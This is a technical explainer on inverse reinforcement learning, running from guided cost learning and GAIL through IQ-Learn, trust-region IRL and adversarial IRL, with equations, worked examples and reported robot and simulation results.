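Computing the expected visits to every state requires a known map, which a robot arm doesn't have. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to put a plate into a dish rack. It described the robot's state with 32 continuous numbers: seven joint angles, the coordinates of three points on the gripper, and the speeds of all of these. Dividing each number's range into ten steps would give $10^{32}$ cells. The dynamics were also unknown, because nobody had equations for what happens when the plate touches the rack.

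Under these conditions, nobody can compute the partition function, which is now an integral over every motion the arm could make. Finn and colleagues estimated it from motions that the robot actually tried, and used RL to make those motions more informative. This let them train a neural reward on a real arm. When they used that reward to train a new policy, it mostly didn't work on the harder of their two tasks.

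### Estimating the partition function from samples

Relative entropy IRL, introduced in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011), had already handled unknown dynamics. The learner runs a fixed policy, records the trajectories, and reweights them to stand in for trajectories drawn from the model. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the state changes that follow. The state-change probabilities are unknown, but they are the same for the model and the sampling policy, so they cancel in the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities.

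Boularias and colleagues tested this in a simulation of the toy in which a player swings a ball on a string into a cup. A reward learned from ten recorded human throws led to a 100% success rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories. But the reward was a weighted sum of 290 hand-made features, including whether the ball was in the cup.

Finn and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They worked with costs, so the maximum entropy model gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}/Z$. If a sampling policy produces trajectories with density $q(\tau)$, then multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over samples:

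$$Z = \int e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}\,d\tau = \int q(\tau)\,\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\,d\tau \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

This is importance sampling, and the $w_j$ are importance weights. Suppose the robot has tried two motions.

| Sample | Cost | exp(−cost) | Density $q$ | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.5 | 0.736 | 60% |
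| 2 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.498 | 40% |

The estimate of $Z$ is the average weight, 0.617. Without the division by $q$, the shares would be 88% and 12%. The second motion gets a larger share than its cost alone would give it because the sampler rarely produces motions like it, so each one represents more of the motions the sampler missed.

Training minimises the average cost of the $N$ demonstrations plus $\log Z$, and the gradient is

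$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla c_\theta(\tau_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,\nabla c_\theta(\tau_j).$$

A step against this gradient lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples. The first motion gets 60% of the increase and the second gets 40%. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on this way of estimating $Z$.

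### Why the sampler has to improve

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the samples. A third motion with a cost of 1 and a sampling density of only 0.001 would have a weight of 368. If it were sampled along with the other two, it would make up 99.7% of the total weight, but the sampler almost never produces it. Until it does, nothing in training pushes the motion's cost up, even if the motion slams the plate into the rack. A poor sampler therefore leads to a poor reward, which assigns low costs in places the robot has never been.

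The best sampler would have a density proportional to $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}$, because every weight would then equal $Z$ and the estimate would have no error. That is the distribution the model itself predicts, and it changes whenever the cost does. Finn and colleagues approached it by alternating between the two. In each round:

1. The robot runs its current controller a few times and adds the recordings to a growing collection.
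2. The cost network trains on the demonstrations and the whole collection.
3. An RL step changes the controller to lower the expected cost while keeping its motions varied.

For the third step, they fitted a simple linear model of the dynamics around the latest motions, calculated a better controller from it, and limited how far the new controller could move from the old one. They needed the limit because the linear model is accurate only near the motions it was fitted to. The limit also stops the controller from adapting too closely to an early, inaccurate cost. Since the samples come from many successive controllers, the density in each weight is an average over all of them.

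Earlier IRL algorithms typically solved the whole RL problem after each change to the reward. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost after each small improvement to the policy, which takes much less time on a physical robot. The motions the robot performs for RL also serve as the samples for estimating $Z$.

Finn and colleagues tested the importance weights on a simulated point mass, where they knew the true distribution of the demonstrations. The full method produced a distribution close to the true one. Without the weights, the method found roughly the right average motion but greatly overestimated how much the motions varied. When the RL step lowered the cost without also rewarding variety, the motions didn't vary at all.

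### Adding the demonstrations to the samples

Training the network on small random batches creates another problem. If the samples in a batch include no demonstrations, the network can keep reducing the loss by raising the cost of the samples while keeping the cost of the demonstrations low. The loss then has no lower bound, and Finn and colleagues reported that training often diverged in this way.

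They fixed it by adding the batch's demonstrations to its samples. With one demonstration $\tau_d$ among $M$ samples, $Z$ is at least as large as that demonstration's own term, so

$$L \ge c_\theta(\tau_d) + \log\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_d)}}{M\,q(\tau_d)} = -\log\big(M\,q(\tau_d)\big).$$

The cost cancels, which leaves a lower bound on the loss that the network can't change. The density of a human demonstration is unknown, so Finn and colleagues approximated it by fitting a single Gaussian to all the demonstrations. On the point-mass task, this did only slightly worse than using the true density.

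The demonstrations also improve coverage. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016), which reformulates the method as training a discriminator, points out that the demonstrations have low cost by design. Including them therefore guarantees some samples in the low-cost region, where missing samples would do the most damage.

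### Two assumptions about the cost

A network with thousands of weights can explain 25 demonstrations in a great many ways. Finn and colleagues narrowed the choice with two penalties, known as regularisers. The first applies to demonstrations and samples alike and favours a cost that changes at a steady rate:

$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau) = \sum_t \Big[\big(c_\theta(x_{t+1}) - c_\theta(x_t)\big) - \big(c_\theta(x_t) - c_\theta(x_{t-1})\big)\Big]^2.$$

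Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 on successive steps incur no penalty, while 10, 10, 10 and 4 incur a penalty of 36. The penalty assumes that the task has no sudden turning points, such as a latch going from shut to open. A smooth cost is also easier for RL to optimise, because even small improvements in the robot's behaviour lower it.

The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and favours a cost that falls as the motion proceeds:

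$$g_{\text{mono}}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\max\big(0,\; c_\theta(x_t) - c_\theta(x_{t-1}) - 1\big)\big]^2.$$

Finn and colleagues describe this as encouraging a strict decrease in cost, although the formula as printed penalises only rises of more than one unit per step. It suits tasks in which the demonstrator moves steadily closer to a final state, such as placing a plate, but not stirring a pot, where the spoon keeps returning to the same place.

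In simulated tests of reaching and peg insertion, the steady-rate penalty helped in all four settings and the falling-cost penalty helped in three. Without the steady-rate penalty, the arm never got the peg into the hole. Like Ng and Russell's preference for simple rewards, both penalties come from the designers, not the demonstrations.

### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues chose two tasks for the PR2 robot that are hard to specify by hand. In the first, the robot had to put a plate gently into a specific slot of a dish rack. Their hand-written cost had produced fast, rough motions that cracked a plate. In the second, the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, keeping the first cup upright until it reached the second. It had to locate the second cup from camera images, which a separately trained network reduced to a few feature points.

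A person demonstrated each task by guiding the arm by hand. The main text lists 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but the appendix lists 20 for the dish task. The dish task counted as a success if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. For pouring, the score was the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy trained on the finished cost |
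|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Relative entropy IRL used the same kind of network here, and both methods started from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration. Guided cost learning used fewer samples, with 90 against 100 on the dish task, and 75 and 130 against 150 each at the two cup positions. The main difference was that its sampler improved during training. In the simulated tests, giving the older methods more samples generally didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution.

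The affine cost, which used the raw state in place of the network's learned features, failed completely at pouring. This is fairly good evidence that the task needed a nonlinear cost. An attempt to compute the cost directly from pixels also failed, because too many different costs fitted the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues didn't compare their method with behavioural cloning, so the experiment doesn't show that learning a cost was better than copying the motions.

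### Reusing the pouring cost

The 84.7% is the score of policies that the robot trained together with the cost, at the cup positions used for the test. Finn and colleagues also tested the transfer claim by freezing the learned cost and using it to train a new policy for a new cup position. The score fell to 34%, or about five almonds out of 15.

They attribute this to the cost being valid only locally. The demonstrations covered a small part of the ways in which the task can vary, and the samples covered only the motions the sampler tried. On the robot, the sampler started close to the average demonstration, so the network was trained on few examples of very bad pouring. It learned to distinguish good motions from slightly worse ones nearby. A new policy may start much further from the demonstrations, where the cost is mostly extrapolation. When cost learning continued at the new position,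 the robot's attempts there gave the network examples of motions that needed a higher cost, and the policy usually succeeded.

The dish cost, by contrast, worked just as well when reused, probably because its inputs were the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target slot. These inputs stay the same when the slot and gripper move together, so the designers had already built in much of the cost's ability to transfer to new slot positions. For pouring, the network had to learn from visual features how the cup's position mattered.

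Finn and colleagues recommended keeping the policy and discarding the learned cost on tasks like pouring. This is a sensible way to get a working robot, but it gives up the main reason for preferring a reward to a policy. The cost was useful for training one policy, and that policy's good score is weak evidence that the cost describes the task.

Later experiments showed the same problem in other kinds of reward learning. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for a simulated running robot from comparisons between pairs of short clips. Longer training improved the policy that produced the clips, but it made new policies trained from scratch on the finished reward perform worse. They suspect that the better policy produced too few clips of the transition from bad running to good, which a new policy needs to learn from.

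Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that rewards from modern deep IRL often fail to train a new policy, even in the original environment. On a simulated four-legged robot, the new policy's true return was negative. They blame the practice, also used in guided cost learning, of making only a small policy improvement between reward updates. A reward trained only to correct the current policy may not help a new policy starting from scratch. Retraining worked much better when they trained several reward networks on the trajectories of all past policies, averaged the networks' outputs, and occasionally restarted the policy from scratch.

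Better coverage can't remove the ambiguity that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch described in demonstrations from a single environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured how much this ambiguity affects transfer in random environments with 20 states. They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations and tested them on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The worst-case loss of return was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one set of dynamics and 0.03 when they were spread evenly over ten very different ones. A policy cloned from a single set of dynamics lost 0.15, so it transferred slightly better than a reward learned from a single set.

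A recent robot experiment got much better results on a test similar to the almond one. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used five demonstrations to learn a reward for opening a box, then moved the box and trained a robot arm with the same reward. After 30 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts when the box was shifted 5 cm in each direction, and in 19 of 20 when it was shifted 10 cm. The RL also used a success-or-failure signal, but training with that signal alone led to no successes.

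Xu and colleagues' reward is a short program written by a language model, with fitted numerical settings. Its inputs are the positions of tracked points relative to the objects, so moving the box changes little, as with the plate and the slot. When they replaced the program with a neural network in simulation, the network tracked progress through successful attempts slightly better. But it was much worse at ranking successes, partial failures and random motions, and its correlation with the true ranking was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program. The network was trained only on successes, so it had little basis for judging anything else.

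## Generative adversarial imitation, where a classifier supplies the reward

On tasks like pouring almonds, Finn and colleagues kept the policy and discarded the cost function. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) similarly questioned spending so much computation on a cost function that doesn't directly yield actions, when most people who run IRL want a policy. Their method, GAIL, trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's.

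GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning on most of the simulated robots tested. But it is hard to train reliably, and if training succeeds perfectly, the final reward is the same everywhere.

### What IRL followed by RL amounts to

The argument behind GAIL uses the occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s\mid \pi).$$

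A policy's expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ have the same expected return under every reward. The occupancy measure also determines the policy. If a taxi driver reaches a junction ten times and turns left eight times, the policy there is to turn left with probability 0.8.

Ho and Ermon let the cost be any function of state and action, which is as flexible as a cost can be. To stop it from overfitting, they subtracted a penalty $\psi(c)$, the regulariser. IRL then looks for the cost on which the demonstrator beats every other policy by the widest margin after paying the penalty, and RL finds the best policy for that cost. They proved that the two steps together produce the policy

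$$\arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_c\Big[\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The function $\psi^*$ acts as a distance. It is the largest difference in cost that any cost function can find between the two behaviours, minus the penalty for using that function. IRL followed by RL is therefore a roundabout way of matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and the regulariser decides how to measure the mismatch. The proof treats the problem as a game between cost and policy. The game has a saddle point, IRL finds the cost at that point, and RL finds the policy at the same point, so one can also look for the policy directly.

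With a constant regulariser, the learner has to match the demonstrator exactly. This is useless in practice, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from a finite set of demonstrations, which is almost all of them. If the regulariser permits only rewards that are weighted sums of given features, the method reduces to Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature averages, which works in large environments but misses any behaviour the features don't capture.

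Ho and Ermon's own regulariser permits any negative cost and heavily penalises costs near zero on the demonstrator's actions. The distance it produces is

$$\psi^*_{\text{GA}}(\rho_\pi-\rho_E) = \max_D \sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, where $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner. The corresponding cost is $\log D$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best classifier, $D = \rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. With this classifier, the objective equals, apart from a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which adds up how far each distribution is from the average of the two and is zero only when they are identical. GAIL takes its name from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by fooling a classifier and minimise the same divergence.

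### The training loop

GAIL repeats three operations:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises $D$ on the learner's recordings and lowers it on the demonstrator's.
3. An RL algorithm takes one step to increase the policy's return, with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one step.

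Generative adversarial imitation needs neither a map nor an estimate of the partition function. Like guided cost learning, it alternates between fitting a cost function and improving a policy, but Ho and Ermon derived it quite differently.

Suppose the task consists of a single junction where the demonstrator turns left 80% of the time, and the discriminator is always optimal. The table shows the discriminator's output and the resulting rewards for three learners.

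| Learner turns left | $D$(left) | Reward for left | $D$(right) | Reward for right | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.385 | 0.956 | 0.714 | 0.336 | 0.101 |
| 95% | 0.543 | 0.611 | 0.200 | 1.609 | 0.055 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |

A learner that turns left half the time gets more reward for turning left than right, so it should turn left more often. If it overshoots to 95%, the retrained discriminator gives more reward for turning right. The reward favours whichever action the current learner takes too rarely, so it changes when the learner does. A policy that fully optimised the reward in the first row would always turn left, so training has to change the policy in small steps.

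### Results on simulated robots

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 376 sensor readings run. The demonstrators were programs that RL had trained on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 pairs of state and action. These are the scores with the smallest sets of demonstrations on the six harder tasks:

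| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker (two legs) | 4 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

With 25 demonstrations, cloning came close to the demonstrator on Hopper, but on Humanoid it reached only 5,661 even with 240. The exception was Reacher, where cloning did well and GAIL with four demonstrations scored below a random policy's −43.2.

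Ho and Ermon attribute cloning's failures to small errors that compound. GAIL's learner practises in the environment, and when it reaches states the demonstrator never visited, it gets little reward, so it learns to return to those in the demonstrations. This fairly directly supports the claim that a learner can use a reward to learn how to recover from errors. Cloning needs no practice in the environment, whereas GAIL took 25 million steps on most of the robots and 75 million on Humanoid, about as many as RL needed with the true reward.

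Part of the advantage may come from a bias towards long episodes. On Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, the episode ends when the robot falls over. The reward $-\log D$ is always positive, so a robot collects more of it by staying upright longer, however little it resembles the demonstrator. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents to compare more than 50 design choices, including the form of the reward. On tasks that can end early, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives. That advantage disappeared when they added an artificial state to represent the time after an episode ends, so that the discriminator could score early endings too. They concluded that the bias towards long episodes, rather than imitation, had accounted for much of the learning. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, so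 its result is the one in the table least affected by this bias.

Orsini and colleagues also found that the best reward formula changed when the demonstrations came from people instead of programs. They warn that algorithms tuned on synthetic demonstrations may do badly on human ones, and Ho and Ermon's demonstrations were all synthetic.

### No better than the demonstrator, and no reward left over

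GAIL scored slightly above the demonstrator on several tasks. With 240 demonstrations on Humanoid, it averaged 10,362 with a standard deviation of 61 between runs, whereas the demonstrator averaged 9,575 with a standard deviation of 1,751. The learner probably avoided some of the demonstrator's bad runs. The objective does not reward outperforming the demonstrator, because the divergence is smallest when the two occupancy measures are equal, and then the learner earns exactly the demonstrator's return. A learner that found a better way to run would visit different states, and the discriminator would penalise the difference. Improving further on the demonstrator requires other information, such as a task reward added to the discriminator's reward.

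Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward is 0.693 everywhere, as the last row of the junction table shows. A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, which is the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described. Real training stops short of a perfect match, but the discriminator it leaves behind is specific to correcting the last policy. It would reward a new policy for whatever the last one did too rarely. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis accordingly classify GAIL as imitation from demonstrations and keep IRL as a separate category. A later method, adversarial IRL, restricts the form of the discriminator so that a reusable reward can be extracted from it.

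### Atari, and why training is unstable

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tried adversarial IRL on games played from images. An Atari screen in the usual format has 28,224 inputs. Their baseline, which changed the published algorithm as little as possible, never beat random play on Atari. On the racing game Enduro, the baseline scored zero, a stabilised version scored some points, and the demonstrator scored more than 400. The stabilised policies accelerated and stayed on the road but did not learn to avoid other cars. On Catcher, a much simpler game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the stabilised version nearly matched the demonstrator.

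One cause was overfitting. The discriminator trained on only 1,024 steps of recent play at a time, and it could recognise the demonstrations it was trained on without learning what good play looks like. When Tucker and colleagues tested it on new trajectories from the same demonstrator, it attributed too many of them to the learner. Training on several rounds of play at once reduced the problem and improved scores the most. Another cause was that the reward kept changing. RL algorithms judge an action by comparing it with value estimates learned from past rewards, which here came from earlier versions of the discriminator. Tucker and colleagues kept the mean and spread of the reward fixed, which helps but doesn't stop the discriminator from changing which behaviour it rewards.

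A discriminator can also be too accurate to train the policy well. If it outputs 0.99 for one of the learner's actions and 0.999 for another, the rewards are 0.010 and 0.001, and the policy can learn almost nothing from the difference. The discriminator therefore has to improve at about the same pace as the policy. Orsini and colleagues found that the discriminator's best learning rate can be 100 to 300 times lower than the RL algorithm's. They also tested Ho and Ermon's suggestion of starting from a cloned policy to reduce the practice the learner needs, but this helped very little because the untrained discriminator and value estimates quickly ruined the cloned policy.

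### IQ-Learn: one function in place of two players

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the game by learning a single function. Soft value iteration starts from a reward and computes $Q$, which in turn gives the soft value $V$ and the policy. Garg and colleagues ran the first step backwards and recovered the reward from $Q$:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

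Any $Q$ therefore defines both a policy and the reward for which that policy is optimal. If two actions have $Q$-values of 2 and 1, then $V$ is 2.31 and the policy takes the first action 73% of the time. If that action leads to a state with a value of 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its implied reward is $2 - 1.35 = 0.65$.

Training adjusts $Q$ to raise the implied rewards on the demonstrator's steps and lower the value of the starting states, which is the learner's expected return. A penalty on the squared rewards keeps them from growing without limit. With a finite number of states and actions, this objective has a single peak, so ordinary gradient ascent can find it. With continuous actions, a second network has to approximate the policy, but the two networks are no longer trained against each other.

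With 20 demonstrations per game, IQ-Learn matched the demonstrator on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout, while GAIL still played at a near-random level after a million steps. IQ-Learn was the first of these methods to do well from Atari images, and its results are good evidence that adversarial training was a large part of the problem. With one demonstration on Humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL.

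Other groups got less convincing results with IQ-Learn. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, found its training unstable and copied two of its scores from the original paper because they couldn't reproduce them. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, measured a score of 1,848 for IQ-Learn on Humanoid. GAIL's score with one Humanoid demonstration was 3,016 in Zeng and colleagues' tests and 508 in Chen and colleagues'. Because scores differ this much between papers, a method's margin over GAIL in any one paper is weak evidence of how much better it is.

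Another weakness of the implied reward, which Garg and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on the dynamics of the training environment, because it contains the value of the next state. On Hopper it had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. But when Zeng and colleagues reused IQ-Learn's reward on an ant with altered legs, the new policy scored −1, compared with 320 for one trained on the true reward.

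### Maximum-likelihood IRL: keeping an explicit reward

Zeng and colleagues kept a separate reward network and looked for the reward whose optimal policy gives the demonstrator's actions the highest probability. Behavioural cloning also maximises the probability of those actions, but here the policy must be trained by RL on the reward, so it is also trained in states that the demonstrations don't cover. The gradient has the same two terms as in the maximum entropy model, one averaged over the demonstrator's trajectories and the other over trajectories from the reward's optimal policy.

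Like guided cost learning, the algorithm alternates small policy and reward updates instead of finding an optimal policy each time. Each reward update uses one expert trajectory and one from the current policy. Guided cost learning had no convergence guarantee, but Zeng and colleagues proved that their version converges if the reward changes slowly enough relative to the policy. The average squared gradient then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. This leads to the best fit for a linear reward, but for a neural network it guarantees only a point where the gradient is zero. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the guarantees for neural rewards, but only for very wide networks.

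Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the two halves of the gradient cancel and the reward stops changing, whereas GAIL's reward flattens toward a single value. On the altered ant, a version whose reward depended only on the state scored 188, well below 320 but far above IQ-Learn's −1.

### Two kinds of trust region

Individual updates can still make the fit worse, despite the convergence proof. TRPO addressed a similar problem in ordinary RL by confining each update to a trust region, a neighbourhood in which the estimates behind the update are still reliable. Two recent methods apply this idea to IRL.

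Trust Region Reward Optimization, by Chen and colleagues, limits how far the reward can move. After a reward update, the current policy is no longer optimal, and a new optimal policy would earn more. Comparing the demonstrator with the old policy therefore makes the update look better than it is. Chen and colleagues bounded the error. If $\ell$ is the true fit, $\ell_{\text{old}}$ is the fit computed with the old policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in reward for any state and action, then

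$$\ell(\theta_{\text{new}}) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - C\epsilon.$$

The two sides are equal if the reward doesn't change, so updating to the reward that maximises the right side never lowers the probability of the demonstrator's actions, provided that RL finds the exact optimal policy each time.

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula for the constant $C$ gives about 2.7 billion, which permits almost no change. The practical version, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces $C$ with a coefficient that adapts during training, and measures the change in reward only on sampled states. These changes remove the strict guarantee, but PIRO still had the best score on eight of nine tasks. The exception was Hopper, where it scored 3,362 and GAIL scored 3,536. PIRO beat the demonstrator on four of the locomotion tasks, by up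 to 8%. On the one task with human demonstrations, turning a pen in a robot hand, it scored 254 compared with the demonstrator's 1,063, and no other method scored more than 44.

TRIRL, the method in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), also trains a classifier, but uses it to estimate $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. It multiplies this estimate by a constant $\beta$ and mixes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the result into a running reward. RL then finds the best policy for the new reward within a fixed distance of the old policy. This limit keeps the search short and local, but the resulting policy isn't optimal overall for the new reward.

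Diwan and colleagues' main result is that it is optimal for a different reward, which they can write down. Penalising distance from the old policy with strength $\eta$ has the same effect as adding $\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ to the reward. Since the old policy was optimal for the old reward, $\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ equals the old reward plus a shaping term that doesn't affect the best policy. Staying close to the old policy therefore amounts to mixing in more of the old reward:

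$$r_{\text{new}} = \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\eta}\Big)\,r_{\text{old}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\eta}\,\beta\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the limit on the policy corresponds to $\eta = 3$, the corrected step is 0.05. After each round, TRIRL has a reward and a policy that is optimal for it, without solving the whole RL problem. The limit on the policy guarantees that the IRL objective improves every round and that the learner's occupancy measure moves closer to the demonstrator's. This guarantee assumes an exact estimate of the ratio, so a very accurate classifier helps TRIRL, even though it tends to break GAIL.

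Across eight simulated tasks, including walking and running on a model of the Unitree G1 humanoid, TRIRL scored 0.788 on a scale where the demonstrator gets 1. GAIL, the best of the five earlier methods compared, scored 0.330. The advertised factor of 2.4 is the ratio of these scores, which average the middle half of the runs, with 20 runs per task. The comparison left out maximum-likelihood IRL and PIRO, so it doesn't show which trust region works better. A GAIL variant with the same limit on policy changes did poorly, which suggests that the correction to the reward matters. TRIRL used about seven times as much graphics memory as GAIL.

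Diwan and colleagues also froze the learned rewards and trained policies on them from scratch in the same environment. On the ant, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.63 for TRIRL and from 0.59 to 0.10 for adversarial IRL. For this test, TRIRL used a reward linear in learned features, so some of its advantage may come from that simpler form.

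## Reusing a learned reward when the environment changes

A reward that transfers should still rank behaviour correctly after a wall has moved or a robot has lost the use of a leg. The pouring cost failed a milder test, with only 34% of the almonds landing in the cup when it was at a new position, and GAIL leaves no reward to reuse. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to separate what the demonstrator wants from how the training environment works. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), alternates between training a classifier and a policy as GAIL does, but one part of the classifier can serve as a reward in other environments. AIRL worked on a four-legged robot with two disabled legs, where a copied policy failed. Other groups have had less success with it, and theoretical work has shown that demonstrations guarantee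 little about a reward in new conditions.

### Shaping, and a door that moves

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one can choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state and change the reward to

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing the best policy. Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The additions cancel along a trajectory, because each state's $\Phi$ enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Over an infinite run only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every trajectory from the starting state $s_0$. For someone who doesn't know the dynamics, these are the only additions certain to be harmless. They are also invisible to an IRL algorithm, which has only the behaviour to go on.

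Suppose a corridor has three cells, A, B and C, and a room runs alongside all three. The door to the room is at C. A robot starts at B and can go left, go right or try to enter the room, and it stays put if it hits a wall. The true reward is −1 for every step that begins in the corridor, and the run ends when the robot enters the room. Without discounting, the best return is −1 from C, −2 from B and −3 from A. Using these values as $\Phi$ gives the following shaped reward for each action.

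| Cell | Left | Right | Enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The robot's best route is still to go right and enter. The return of that route rises from −2 to 0, and the return of a detour through A rises from −4 to −2, so the ranking is unchanged.

Suppose the door now moves to A. Under the true reward, the robot should go left and enter, for a return of −2. Under the shaped reward, that route earns −3, while going right and pushing against the wall at C earns 0 forever, so a robot trained on the shaped reward would never reach the room.

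The shaping does harm because it is recorded by action. The entry for "enter" at C includes the value of the room, since that action used to lead there. If the reward depended on where the robot ended up, each push against the wall would earn −1, the route through the new door would earn 0, and the robot would take that route. A reward that depends only on the current cell, with −1 anywhere in the corridor, also avoids the problem.

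### A classifier with the policy built in

The form of AIRL's classifier comes from the 2016 paper in which Finn and colleagues linked generative adversarial networks to IRL. If $p$ is the density of the demonstrator's trajectories and $q$ the density of the learner's, the best classifier outputs $p/(p+q)$. (The output here is the probability that the behaviour came from the demonstrator, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention.) An image generator usually offers no way to compute how likely it was to produce a given picture, so the classifier has to learn the whole fraction. A policy's action probabilities are available, so Finn and colleagues filled in $q$ and learned only $p$, for which they used the maximum entropy model:

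$$D(\tau) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)}.$$

They proved that training this classifier is equivalent to guided cost learning. The value of $Z$ that minimises the classifier's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. The gradient for the cost is the same in both methods, and the learner's loss is its expected cost minus its entropy. The best cost doesn't depend on the learner, unlike GAIL's reward.

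Finn and colleagues did not run any experiments. When Fu and colleagues implemented the method, it failed on three of four simulated tasks and worked only on the simplest, a pendulum. A classifier that judges whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy little to learn from. AIRL therefore judges one step at a time:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a learned function and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. The two fractions have the same denominator, which cancels:

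$$\log\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi} - \log\frac{\pi}{e^{f}+\pi} = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ over the policy's own actions is the policy's entropy. The learner therefore maximises $f$ while keeping its actions varied, which is maximum entropy RL with $f$ as the reward.

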